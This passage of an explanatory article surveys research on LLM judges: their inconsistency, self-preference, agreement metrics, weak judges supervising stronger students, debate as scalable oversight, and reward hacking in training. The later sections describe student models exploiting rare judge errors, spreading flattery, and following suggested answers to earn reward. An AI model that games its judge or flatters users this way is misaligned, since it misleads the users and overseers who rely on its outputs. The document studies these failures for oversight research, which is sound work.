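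The second kind involves three or more answers. A judge's preferences may form a circle, which leaves no best answer. The judge may also call A and B equal, and B and C equal, but still prefer A to C. Among sets of five answers, 24.3% of GPT-4o's and 15.2% of Llama's contained at least one such contradiction. Most of the contradictions involved ties, which makes them less worrying than circles, because two differences that are each too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one.

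The *TrustJudge* method averages the judge's probabilities instead of using its written verdicts. It scores answers on a 100-point scale and compares them in both orders. With GPT-4o, mismatches between scores and comparisons fell from 28.0% to 22.6%, and sets of five answers with contradictory comparisons fell from 24.3% to 6.0%. Accuracy on comparisons, measured against human-checked labels, rose only from 78.7% to 81.5%, so most of the wrong verdicts remained even though the judge was more consistent.

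SAGE also found contradictions in newer judges. Feng and colleagues counted how many of a judge's 30 verdicts on a question would have to change to produce a consistent ranking. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 4.08 changes on the hard version. Each pair of answers that received inconsistent verdicts when their order was swapped needs at least one change, and these pairs account for 3.75 of the 4.08. Circular preferences that order effects could not explain therefore added very little. Judges were less consistent between scoring answers and comparing them, and even the best judge's scores matched its comparisons on only 41.5% of hard pairs.

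The researchers suspect that a judge changes its criteria to suit the pair it is comparing, which they call situational preference. If one explanation of autumn leaves is accurate, another is clear and a third is lively, a judge might choose the accurate one over the clear one, the clear one over the lively one, and the lively one over the accurate one. Each choice would look sensible on its own, but together they would give no consistent ranking.

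In a test of this idea, the judge wrote one rubric for each question and used it for every pair of answers. Inconsistency between orders fell by 16.1% and the number of changes needed for a consistent ranking fell by 11.0%, so most of the inconsistency remained. The reductions suggest that shifting criteria are part of the problem, although writing a rubric may also help by making the judge think about the question first.

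Panels helped less. Three strong judges voting together gave inconsistent verdicts on 24.5% of hard pairs, compared with 25.0% for the best member alone. For a panel of weaker judges, the figures were 40.0% and 41.5%. Voting cancels errors that the members make independently, but not those that similar models share. Having several copies of one model debate before a verdict raised inconsistency on hard pairs from 38.6% to 65.1% for a small Qwen model, but lowered it from 64.9% to 51.8% for a larger one.

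Specialised training brought the largest improvements in the study. Five of six small judges trained for the task were 21% to 35% less inconsistent than the models they started from, and the sixth was 10% more inconsistent. Even the best of the six gave inconsistent verdicts on 44% of hard pairs.

### Favouring one's own answers

A judge shows self-preference when it favours its own answers, or those of similar models, more than their quality justifies. Counting how often it picks its own answers can't reveal this, because those answers may be better. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses only pairs in which the two answers are about equal in quality.

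Twenty models answered 100 questions, and two other models, GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10. The researchers treated two answers as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally rated ones from other models, seeing each pair in both orders. The researchers measured how often a model chose its own answer both times, then subtracted how often it chose a nominated answer both times when neither answer was its own.

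LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, had the strongest self-preference. It chose its own answer in 74.1% of equal pairs, 30.7 percentage points above its baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured other models' answers, choosing its own in 19.3% of pairs against a baseline of 42.2%. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured those of other models, and three showed no significant preference either way.

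More capable models were not reliably fairer. DeepSeek-V3.2 had a self-preference score of 0.226, while an older version, DeepSeek-V3-0324, scored 0.024. Each model also judged 100 pairs in which one answer was clearly better. Seven of the 20 models chose correctly less than 80% of the time, so their self-preference scores mean little. Kimi-K2-Thinking was right 51% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

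Yang and colleagues also intended the baseline to remove general preferences in style, but it cannot do so fully. The nominated answer is arbitrary, so the baseline reflects how often a judge sticks to a choice, not which styles it prefers. A judge that prefers detailed, bulleted answers and also writes them would score high on self-preference without recognising its own work. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) supports this explanation. It finds that both the style of the answers and the judge's post-training data influence self-preference. "Equal quality" also depends on the verdicts of two particular models. If both missed merits in LongCat's answers, LongCat's fair verdicts in favour of those answers would look like bias.

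For training, a judge's preference for its own style matters more than its recognition of its own work. When the same student model writes both answers in a pair, authorship gives neither an advantage, but one answer may still be closer to the judge's style. Authorship matters more when a dataset mixes answers from several models.

To reduce self-preference, the researchers had judges choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority choice. This reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5% in four models that had shown it strongly. LongCat's fell by 69.9%, so the other three improved much less. Asking judges to reason before giving a verdict sometimes made self-preference slightly worse.

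### Agreement beyond chance

Most claims that a judge is good enough rest on its agreement with people, and a high percentage can be misleading. If 90 of 100 answers are correct, a judge that passes everything agrees with an accurate human 90% of the time without having judged anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

$P_o$ is the observed agreement. $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance if the two raters gave each verdict at the same rates as they actually did, but independently. For the judge that passes everything, both are 0.9, so kappa is 0. When two verdicts are equally common, chance agreement is 50%, and a judge that agrees with people 80% of the time has a kappa of 0.6. Soumik's best result, 71.0% agreement with ties allowed, gives a kappa of 0.549, which is "moderate" on a common scale.

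Correlation, another popular measure, can hide the fact that a judge's scores are consistently too high or too low. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an imaginary judge that scores every answer 0.3 points too low on a scale from 0 to 1. Its scores rise and fall with the human ones, giving a correlation of 0.95, but its kappa is only 0.45. Of the 54 real judges in the study, 36 had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score. Only 27 of those also matched or exceeded the usual level of agreement between people, whose average kappa with each other was 0.801.

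The measure that matters depends on how the developer uses the scores. A judge that is equally harsh to every answer will mislead anyone who uses a fixed pass mark, but its harshness does not change preference labels or GRPO advantages.

Neither measure distinguishes random errors from consistent ones. One judge might disagree with people on a random 20% of pairs, while another might also disagree on 20%, but only where the worse answer is better formatted. Their kappas could be identical, but a model trained on the second judge's labels would learn to improve its formatting. To tell which kind of judge it has, a developer needs to check whether the disagreements share a feature, such as length or layout.

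The human verdicts may also be a poor standard. Chehbouni and colleagues traced how researchers used SummEval, a popular set of human ratings of summaries. The original raters judged fluency from the quality of individual sentences, comparing five summaries at once on a scale from 1 to 5. Later studies of LLM judges changed the definition of fluency or left it out, used scales from 1 to 3 or up to 100, and showed the judge one or two summaries at a time. So a high correlation between the judge's scores and the human ratings doesn't establish that they measured the same thing. Chehbouni and colleagues also cite evidence that correlations can look artificially high when the human raters are unsure.

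### A good correlation and a poor choice

Even a sound agreement score may not show whether a judge can choose between answers to the same prompt. Suppose two answers to an easy prompt have true quality 0.9 and 0.8, and two answers to a hard prompt have true quality 0.3 and 0.2. A judge gives both easy answers 0.85 and both hard answers 0.25. Its scores have a correlation of 0.99 with true quality, but they don't show which answer to either prompt is better.

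Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, found a milder version of this problem in real data. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts from 0 to 100. The gold standard was a set of reference scores that came with the data. The overall correlation was 0.47, which many teams would consider acceptable. To measure how useful the scores were for choosing an answer, Landesberg calculated

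$$\text{recovery} = \frac{Q_{\text{judge}} - Q_{\text{random}}}{Q_{\text{best}} - Q_{\text{random}}}$$

where each $Q$ is the average quality of the answers chosen by the judge, at random, or with perfect knowledge. Recovery was only 21.0%. The judge picked the best of the four answers 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for a random choice.

Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variation in the judge's scores and 81% of the variation in the reference scores. Agreement about which prompts had good answers raised the overall correlation but did not help the judge choose between answers to the same prompt, where the correlation was only 0.27. The judge also used only about 20 different scores, so 66.5% of pairs tied. When the scores differed, they favoured the better answer 67.6% of the time.

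Binary labels can hide the same weakness. If 70% of test pairs are easy and a judge gets 99% of them right, it can score 87% overall while getting only 60% of the close pairs right. When Landesberg added deliberately unhelpful answers to the test, overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, even though the judge was no better at telling similar answers apart.

Direct comparison gave mixed results. On 7,000 pairs, it reduced GPT-5's ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. But when GPT-4.1-mini compared all six pairs among four answers, recovery was only 12.3%, against 26.2% when it scored the answers separately. GPT-5's recovery in that test was also lower with comparisons, at 68.6% against 79.8%, though on only 40 prompts. Recovery also varied widely between judges, from 18.6% for Llama 3.3 70B to 69.4% for GPT-5.2 on a shared set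 of 500 prompts.

Another common remedy is calibration, which uses a sample of trusted labels, often from people, to learn how to adjust a judge's scores. Calibration would correct the imaginary judge that scores everything 0.3 too low. Landesberg tried it on five judges, using the reference scores as the trusted labels. The overall correlation rose by about 23% on average, but recovery fell by 0.3 percentage points. The adjustment could stretch or compress the scale but could not reverse the order of two scores, even when that order was wrong.

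Including answer length in the calibration raised recovery by 2.6 points, mostly by breaking ties, but made the judge 3.7 points less likely to favour the better answer when two scores differed. Calibration can therefore make a judge look much better in an overall comparison with human labels without making its preference labels more accurate.

The main study compared answers from different models and instructions. In a pilot closer to training, Llama 3.3 70B wrote four answers to each of 24 prompts, GPT-4.1-mini judged them, and GPT-5.2 supplied the gold standard. The overall correlation was 0.70, but recovery was only 2.2%. The recovery figure is very uncertain because there were so few prompts. Still, a developer can cheaply run the same check on a student's own answers before training on a judge's labels.

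## When the student is more capable than the judge

Landesberg could check GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts against better ones from GPT-5.2. A laboratory training its best model has no stronger model to use for this, and for some tasks it has no expert either. The judge then has to grade work it could not have produced.

A weak judge can still train a more capable student if judging a task is easier than doing it. Checking a completed sudoku takes a minute, though solving it may have taken an hour. Training on a weak judge's labels may also produce a student that outperforms the judge, if the labels only have to draw out an ability the student already has. Researchers have tested both possibilities, with mixed results.

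### Grading answers the judge could not have written

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tests how well judges grade answers to questions that they get wrong themselves. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions, such as how to record a two-year telephone lease in a company's accounts, and provided worked solutions. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench and rewrote 15 of the reference answers, which GPT-4 had written and which were wrong or badly reasoned. Six models answered all 200 questions, and human experts marked the 1,200 answers.

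Five of the models then served as judges. In the main comparison, each judge saw a correct and an incorrect answer, in both orders, and had to pick the correct one. The table shows each judge's agreement with the experts as Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance.

| Judge | Questions it could answer, no reference | Questions it could not answer, no reference | The same, with its own answer as reference | The same, with an expert's answer as reference |
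|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

Every judge did worse on the questions it could not answer, and Phi-4 did no better than chance. These models date from 2024. Newer ones would answer more of the questions correctly, but they should still do worse at judging the ones they cannot answer.

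GPT-4o graded poorly on questions it could not answer because it had no correct answer to compare against, not because those questions were harder to grade. When it was shown an expert's answer, its agreement on them rose from 0.30 to 0.83, which is higher than its agreement without a reference on questions it could answer.

Seeing its own solution helps a judge only when that solution is right. It helped all five judges on questions they could answer, but on the others it made four of them worse and left the fifth unchanged. This qualifies an earlier finding by Zheng and colleagues that GPT-4 graded mathematics better when shown its own solution.

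A model can write the reference, as long as someone has checked it. On questions that GPT-4o answered correctly, the judges' kappa was 0.69 with expert references, 0.61 with GPT-4o's checked answers, and 0.46 with no reference. With deliberately wrong references, it was 0.21.

A student that is more capable than its judge gets many questions right that the judge gets wrong. The judge's labels are therefore least reliable on those questions.

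### Correcting a weak judge with trusted labels

A developer could accept a flawed judge and use a few expert labels to correct it. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) works out how many expert labels this can save when the aim is to measure a model's success rate.

The judge marks a very large number of answers, and experts mark $n$ of them. The difference between the two sets of marks on those $n$ answers gives an estimate of the judge's bias, which the developer subtracts from the judge's overall average. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's marks and the experts' marks, the best unbiased estimate is at most as precise as one based on this many expert labels and no judge:

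$$\frac{n}{1-\rho^2}$$

The theorem applies to a judge that agrees with the experts at least half the time, but no more often than the student is right. For such a judge, $\rho^2$ cannot exceed one half, so $n$ expert labels are worth at most $2n$, however many answers the judge marks.

To see why, suppose a student gets 90 out of 100 answers right and a judge's marks are right 90% of the time. The judge makes ten mistakes, as many as the student. At best, it fails all ten wrong answers and ten correct ones, so half of the 20 answers it fails are false alarms. Then $\rho^2$ is 0.44, and 100 expert labels combined with the judge's marks are as informative as 180 expert labels alone. Any other distribution of the ten mistakes gives a lower $\rho^2$.

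The general proof converts the judge's marks into calibrated probabilities, so that answers given a 70% chance of being correct are correct 70% of the time. Let $b$ be the student's success rate and $a$ the average probability that the judge gives to the true mark. Then

$$\rho^2 \le 1 - \frac{1-a}{2b(1-b)}$$

If $a$ is no greater than $b$, the right side is at most $1 - 1/(2b)$, which never exceeds one half. In the example, the judge is certain about the 80 answers it passes and undecided about the 20 it fails, so $a$ is 0.9 and the formula gives 0.44 again.

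In tests on MT-Bench and on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, the saving stayed below a factor of two except when the strongest models judged a far weaker one. However, the theorem assumes that judging a task is as hard as doing it. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the student, the limit rises to a factor of four, and it could be much higher for a task like checking a sudoku.

The theorem is about measuring success rates, and a judge that is useless for that can still rank answers correctly. A second result from Dorner and colleagues is more worrying for training, because it shows that a student's score can fall as the student improves past the judge's own level. Suppose a judge marks 100 yes-or-no questions by comparing each answer with its own, and is right on 80 of them. Student A gets the same 80 right and five more, so it disagrees with the judge on five questions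 and scores 95. Student B gets the same 80 right and ten more, so it scores 90. A perfect student would score 80.

This is an extreme case, because it assumes that the student knows everything the judge knows. When Llama 3 70B, which is 79% accurate on MMLU, supplied the answer key for ten leading models, it put them in the wrong order, though not in fully reversed order. By contrast, a simulated judge that was right only 60% of the time, but made its errors at random, ranked the models almost perfectly.

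### Shared mistakes

A judge is also likely to miss an error that it would have made itself. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far two models share their mistakes on multiple-choice questions, using a formula with the same form as Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

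Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the probability that the two models choose the same option, averaged over the questions, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the same probability for two models that are just as accurate but whose errors are unrelated. A score of 0 means the models agree no more than their accuracy implies.

Nine judges then marked various models' free-text answers to 8,707 difficult questions without seeing reference answers. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct, and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, however, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%. Self-preference therefore extends to models that make mistakes similar to the judge's. After controlling for the models' accuracy, the correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and the marks it received was still between 0.35 and 0.65 for every judge.

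Choosing a judge from a different developer may be becoming a less effective way to avoid shared mistakes. Goel and colleagues found that, among 130 models, the more accurate ones shared more of their mistakes with models of similar ability from other developers. They could not establish why, and their measure covers only multiple-choice answers.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

None of this settles whether a student can learn from poor labels. The best-known evidence that it can comes from OpenAI. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels. They then compared the result with what the larger model achieved when it trained on correct labels:

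$$\text{performance gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak teacher}}$$

If a teacher is 60% accurate, a student trained on its labels reaches 75%, and correct labels would have taken the student to 90%, then the student has recovered half of the gap between 60% and 90%. On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its teacher was a GPT-2-level model. It recovered nearly 80% with an extra training term that rewarded confident predictions, even when they contradicted the teacher.

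The explanation is similar to the earlier one for why a few bits can be enough. The student already learned concepts in pretraining, so the labels only need to indicate which of them the developer wants, and mostly correct labels can do that. To copy the teacher's particular mistakes, the student would have to learn something new.

Burns and colleagues also trained reward models for ChatGPT this way, using preference data, but described the gains as particularly weak. They concluded that ordinary RLHF would probably scale badly to models that people cannot evaluate. They also gave two reasons why their other results might be too optimistic. First, future models may easily copy a human supervisor's mistakes, because they will be very good at modelling human behaviour. Second, GPT-4's pretraining data included a great deal of human-level work, whereas no such examples exist for abilities beyond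 the human level.

Goel and colleagues repeated the language tasks with 12 pairs of open models and found that students gained more when their mistakes differed from the teacher's. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after allowing for the difference in accuracy. The students' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, compared with 86.3% when they trained on correct labels. But the "weak" teachers, though less capable than their students in general, were more accurate on these tasks at the start (79.2%) because they had already trained on them.

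Some of the gain came from the student not copying the teacher's errors. When the teacher was wrong and a student trained on correct labels would have been right, the student was right 71.9% of the time. The student also seems to have learned from the teacher, since it was right on 42.2% of the questions that the teacher got right and a student trained on correct labels would have gotten wrong. Part of that 42.2% may be chance, because two training runs of the same model can differ on borderline questions.

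The most accurate judge therefore isn't necessarily the best teacher. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) develops this idea mathematically. A student filters out some of its judge's errors as it learns, so the judge's value depends on the errors that remain. Identifying those errors still requires some correct labels.

### Preference labels from a smaller model

In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) returned to preference data with newer models, using three public datasets on helpfulness and three on harmlessness. They trained a small model on correct labels for half of each dataset, used it to label the other half, and trained an eight-billion-parameter reward model on those labels. The small model's labels were probabilities, so they held more information than binary labels, which record only which response was preferred.

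A Llama student beat its 1-billion-parameter teacher on all six datasets, by 1.0 to 4.9 percentage points. A Qwen student beat its 1.7-billion-parameter teacher on three datasets and did worse on the other three, with differences ranging from −3.1 to +1.5 points.

Judging from the reported figures, correct labels would have put the Llama student only 1.8 to 5.3 points ahead of its teacher at predicting these preferences, and the Qwen student 0.1 to 3.5 points ahead, even though the students were several times larger. When the gap is this small, the share of it that a student recovers means little. On one dataset, the Qwen student recovered about 1,000% of the gap by gaining 0.8 points.

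Le and colleagues were more interested in how the students did on a different dataset of the same kind, with other prompts and labellers. The students still beat their teachers in 22 of 24 such tests, but they fell an average of 6.4 points short of the ceiling, compared with 1.0 on the dataset they had trained on. Weak labels accounted for only about 1.2 of the 6.4 points. Students trained on correct labels also did worse on the new dataset, so most of the shortfall comes from learning from one narrow set of preferences.

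Penalising the student for moving its internal representations away from the pretrained ones reduced the part due to weak labels from 1.2 points to 0.2. This fits the view that the useful knowledge comes from pretraining and training on weak labels can damage it. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) analyses this view theoretically with a small network that starts with knowledge of its own and learns rewards from a weaker network. Both papers concern reward models, so their tests do not measure another risk, which is that a student that writes its own answers can learn to produce answers the judge favours.

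### Learning from two weak answers

The experiments so far used a weak judge. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) studied weak answers instead. It proposed that a student can learn from the difference between two answers even if both are worse than what the student could write itself.

They first tested this on a feature that is easy to count, the number of sections with bold headings in an answer. Llama-3.2-3B normally wrote 5.9 per answer. They prepared answers with two or three such sections and trained the model on them in several ways.

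| Training | Bold sections per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Imitate answers with 3 sections | 4.4 |
| Imitate answers with 2 sections | 2.9 |
| Prefer 3 sections to 2 | 81.1 |
| Prefer 2 sections to 3 | 1.1 |
| Prefer one answer with 3 sections to another with 3 | 6.1 |

Imitation training brought the model down towards the level of its examples. Preference training with DPO taught it that more sections were better, and it added far more than anything in the data had, until nearly every word was a heading. If a judge had irrationally preferred bold headings, the same labels would have taught the model that preference just as thoroughly.

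Real quality changed in the same direction but by much less. The researchers took a public preference dataset and removed every answer written by a model about as good as Llama-3.2-3B or better. Training Llama-3.1-8B to imitate the remaining preferred answers lowered its average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1. Training it instead with DPO to prefer those answers to the rejected ones raised the average from 63.9 to 64.5.

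In another test, the 8B model learned to prefer its own answers to those of the 3B model, so it never saw a preferred answer better than its own. Its average rose to 64.3. It fell to 63.2 when the researchers reversed the labels, and to 62.7 when the model imitated its own answers. These differences are small, but they are in the directions the hypothesis predicts.

The largest test used Tülu 3, an openly documented assistant with eight billion parameters. Its developers had collected answers from many models, some with more than 70 billion parameters, and had GPT-4o score them, at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues used the same 271,000 prompts and starting model but no judge. They took every preferred answer from one small model and every rejected answer from a smaller model in the same family.

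| Preference data | Benchmark average of the model that wrote the preferred answers | Student's average after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | Many models, some above 70B | 63.0 |

The best of these cheap datasets matched the expensive one. The small models' average scores hide some of their strengths, however. Qwen 2.5 3B scored 63.1 on the MATH benchmark, where the student started at 31.2, so in mathematics the preferred answers came from a better model. School-level word problems are a cleaner case because Llama 3.2 3B scores 75.7 on them, slightly below the student's starting score of 76.0. After learning from Llama, the student scored 81.5.

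### Why the difference can point the right way

Geng and colleagues also proved a version of their hypothesis for logistic regression, a far simpler kind of model, used here to answer yes-or-no questions. Each question is a list of $d$ random numbers, $x$. A model is another list of $d$ numbers, $\theta$, and it answers yes if the weighted sum $\langle\theta, x\rangle$ is positive. A perfect model, $\theta^*$, defines the right answers. Any other model's accuracy depends only on the angle between $\theta$ and $\theta^*$. The model is always right at 0° and does no better than guessing at 90°.

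Two teachers answer every question, and the student learns to prefer the better teacher's answers to the worse teacher's. On average, each update moves the student in the direction

$$v = \frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|} - \frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|}$$

where $\theta_c$ is the better teacher, whose answers the student learns to choose, and $\theta_r$ the worse one. Write $\alpha_c$, $\alpha_r$ and $\alpha_0$ for the cosines of the angles that the two teachers and the student make with $\theta^*$. The part of $v$ that points towards the perfect model has length $\alpha_c - \alpha_r$. This is positive whenever the first teacher is better than the second, even if both are much worse than the student.

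The rest of $v$ comes from the teachers' errors. Training begins by improving the student if

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0\,\langle e_0, e_v\rangle > 0$$

Here $e_0$ and $e_v$ are the parts of the student (scaled to length 1) and of $v$ that are perpendicular to $\theta^*$. The second term does harm only if the update direction repeats the student's errors. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so this term is usually small. For a student that is 80% accurate and teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate, at least 90% of possible teacher pairs improve the student once $d$ exceeds 2,000.

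However, the improvement in that example is tiny. The useful part of $v$ has length 0.28, and the part due to errors has length about 1.25. If those errors are unrelated to the student's, stopping at the best moment raises accuracy from 80% to roughly 80.2%. Training indefinitely would turn the student towards $v$ and lower its accuracy to about 57%. The theorem therefore explains how two bad teachers can improve a better student, but not why Tülu gained six points. Pretraining probably accounts for much of the rest, since a language model can recognise what makes one answer better and apply it more widely.

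The proof also assumes that errors are unrelated, but Goel's results suggest that real models increasingly make the same errors. If the better teacher shares the student's misconceptions and the worse teacher does not, the second term can outweigh the first.

### The preferred answer has to be better

The results of these experiments depend on the preferred answers being better on average, though individual labels can be wrong. When GPT-4o relabelled the best of the small-model datasets, it disagreed with nearly a fifth of the labels, yet training on its labels gave about the same result (62.9, against 63.4 with the original labels). Training on reversed labels made students worse.

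Training on pairs with a real difference in quality doesn't always improve the student either. The researchers trained it on answers from all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models. Larger quality gaps generally helped more, up to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, beyond which widening the gap had no further effect. But the student got worse when it was trained to prefer the 72-billion-parameter model's answers to those of the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model. In those two runs, training made both answers less likely, which can happen because DPO's objective depends only on the difference between their log-likelihoods. The researchers suspect that the student was unlearning good answers, since even the rejected ones were better than its own.

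The main limit of these results for scalable oversight is the source of the labels. Geng and colleagues knew which answer was probably better because they knew which model had written it. A judge comparing two answers from the same student doesn't have that information, so it has to recognise the better answer itself. Krumdick's judges often failed to do this on questions they could not answer. Geng and colleagues' experiments therefore show that training can work with weak answers, but not how weak the judge can be.

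### Giving the judge an argument to read

If the judge can't tell which answer is better, another model might help it. In a debate, two capable models argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge decides between them. Each debater is supposed to expose the other's errors, which would make telling the truth the winning strategy.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested this on nine tasks with 128 questions each. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and the judges were four models, from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. The researchers compared debate with letting the judge answer alone and with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer and the judge can question it. The consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time.

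Debate produced more accurate verdicts than consultancy on every task, though a consultant who is wrong half the time is easy to beat. Compared with a judge answering alone, debate helped most when the judge lacked information. In reading tasks, only the debaters could see the source article, and their quotations made the judge more accurate, though less accurate than if it had read the article itself. In the other tasks, which included mathematics, logic and science, the judge had the same information as the debaters but was less capable, as it would be when judging a more capable student. Debate helped a little or not at all in these tasks.

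The more revealing test let the models choose which answer to defend. When a consultant argued alone for its chosen answer, the judge was as easily convinced by wrong answers as by right ones. Training on these verdicts would reinforce the student's existing answers, whether right or wrong. When an opponent argued for the other answer, the judge accepted correct choices slightly less often but rejected wrong ones much more often.

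Most judges used in training are closer to consultancy, because they read a student's answer with nobody arguing against it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) makes the same comparison for a person deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer, and notes that when people played the consultant, many of the judge's errors arose because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. Consultancy can still help, though. In Bowman and colleagues' study, participants questioned an unreliable chatbot in a similar way and gave better answers than either they or the chatbot gave alone.

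Stronger debaters made judges somewhat more accurate, which is what scalable oversight requires as models improve. Kenton and colleagues also give two reasons to stay optimistic about debate despite the mixed results. First, the judges had probably had far more practice answering questions than weighing arguments, so training them on debates might help. Second, the study did not test debate as a training method, and the theoretical guarantees apply only to debaters that have learned to debate well. The results are therefore weak evidence, for or against, about debate as a source of training labels.

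### Many cheap labels or a few good ones

A developer with a fixed budget can buy many labels from a weak judge or a few from experts. More labels make up for random errors but not for consistent ones. When the student is more capable than the judge, consistent errors are likely because the judge's mistakes are concentrated on the questions it cannot answer.

When experts only mark answers, adding a weaker judge's labels to theirs has limited benefit. Dorner and colleagues showed that, for measuring a student's success rate, unlimited labels from a weaker judge at most double the value of the expert ones. Experts can achieve more by writing or checking reference answers. Each of Krumdick's financial questions took about an hour to prepare with its solution, but a judge can reuse that solution for every answer the student gives to the question. In a GRPO run with 16 answers per prompt and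 ten passes through the data, one hour of expert work would support 160 verdicts.

Expert labels are also useful for checking the condition that Geng's results depend on. Before training, a developer can have experts compare pairs of the student's own answers and see whether the judge picks the better one more than half the time. If the judge is right 60% of the time, about 200 pairs give an 80% chance of distinguishing it from a coin toss at the usual 5% significance level. If it is right 55% of the time, this takes about 800 pairs. The sample has to come from questions that the judge finds hard, because high accuracy on easy questions would hide poor accuracy on hard ones. The experts should also note how serious the judge's mistakes are, since a judge that is right about most pairs can still do harm if it is wrong about the ones that matter.

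When no expert can settle a question, a developer has no reference and cannot run this check. Burns and colleagues describe one alternative, which they call easy-to-hard generalization. The supervisor labels only the easier examples, where it is reliable, and the developer relies on the student to generalize to the harder ones. This avoids the problem of wrong labels, but the student may not transfer well to examples unlike those it was trained on. Le's students fell well short of the ceiling when the dataset changed, even with correct labels.

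## What happens when a student is trained against a judge

Developers measure a judge's accuracy on answers that already exist. During training, the student writes new answers, and each update makes it more likely to write answers like those the judge scored highly. A mistake the judge makes on one answer in 10,000 barely affects its measured accuracy. But if the mistaken score is high enough, training can make that kind of answer the student's usual response. This is reward hacking, in which the student raises its score from the judge without improving the quality the score was meant to measure.

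### How a rare mistake becomes a habit

The $e^{r/\beta}$ factor in the formula behind DPO gives an idea of how large the effect can be. Suppose that ordinary explanations of autumn leaves score 5 out of 10, but one in 10,000 contains a phrase that leads the judge to wrongly give a 9. If $\beta$ is 0.4, the four-point gap multiplies the odds of an answer with that phrase by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Such answers then make up 69% of what the student writes, so the judge's error rate rises from 0.01% to 69%.

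Real training gets there gradually. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows from population genetics to predict how common a behaviour will become under GRPO. In each batch, the behaviour's log-weight, which determines how likely the student is to show it, grows by

$$\Delta\theta = \kappa\eta \cdot \pi \cdot \bar{A}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of answers that show the behaviour, $\bar{A}$ is their average advantage, and $\kappa\eta$ is a constant that depends on the training recipe. A rare behaviour grows slowly at first because few answers show it. If its advantage stays the same, each doubling takes about half as many batches as the one before, so a trick can stay almost invisible for most of a run and then take over quickly.

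A behaviour can also spread without causing the high scores. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that a trait's average level $T$ changes in one update by

$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

Here $s$ measures how strongly an answer shows the trait, and $\omega$ is the factor by which the update changed that answer's probability. If 10% of answers flatter the user, and an update makes those answers 1.2 times as likely, the covariance is 0.02 and flattery rises to 12%. The increase is the same whether the judge prefers flattery or the flattering answers happened to be better in other ways. A trait that no answer shows has a covariance of zero, so it cannot spread until the student happens to produce an answer that shows it.

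One experiment trained a Qwen model with half a billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt included a suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When the suggestions were right at least half the time during training, the model ended up following almost every wrong suggestion in the test, even though every reward had been accurate. The model was weak at arithmetic, so following the suggestion was a good way to earn reward. A more capable student might have learned the arithmetic instead. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers another framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

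### A rising score and a falling one

The classic measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human labels were too expensive for so many measurements, so the researchers used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels for 100,000 pairs of answers. They then optimised answers against the smaller models and scored the results with the gold standard.

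The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Two formulas fit the gold score well:

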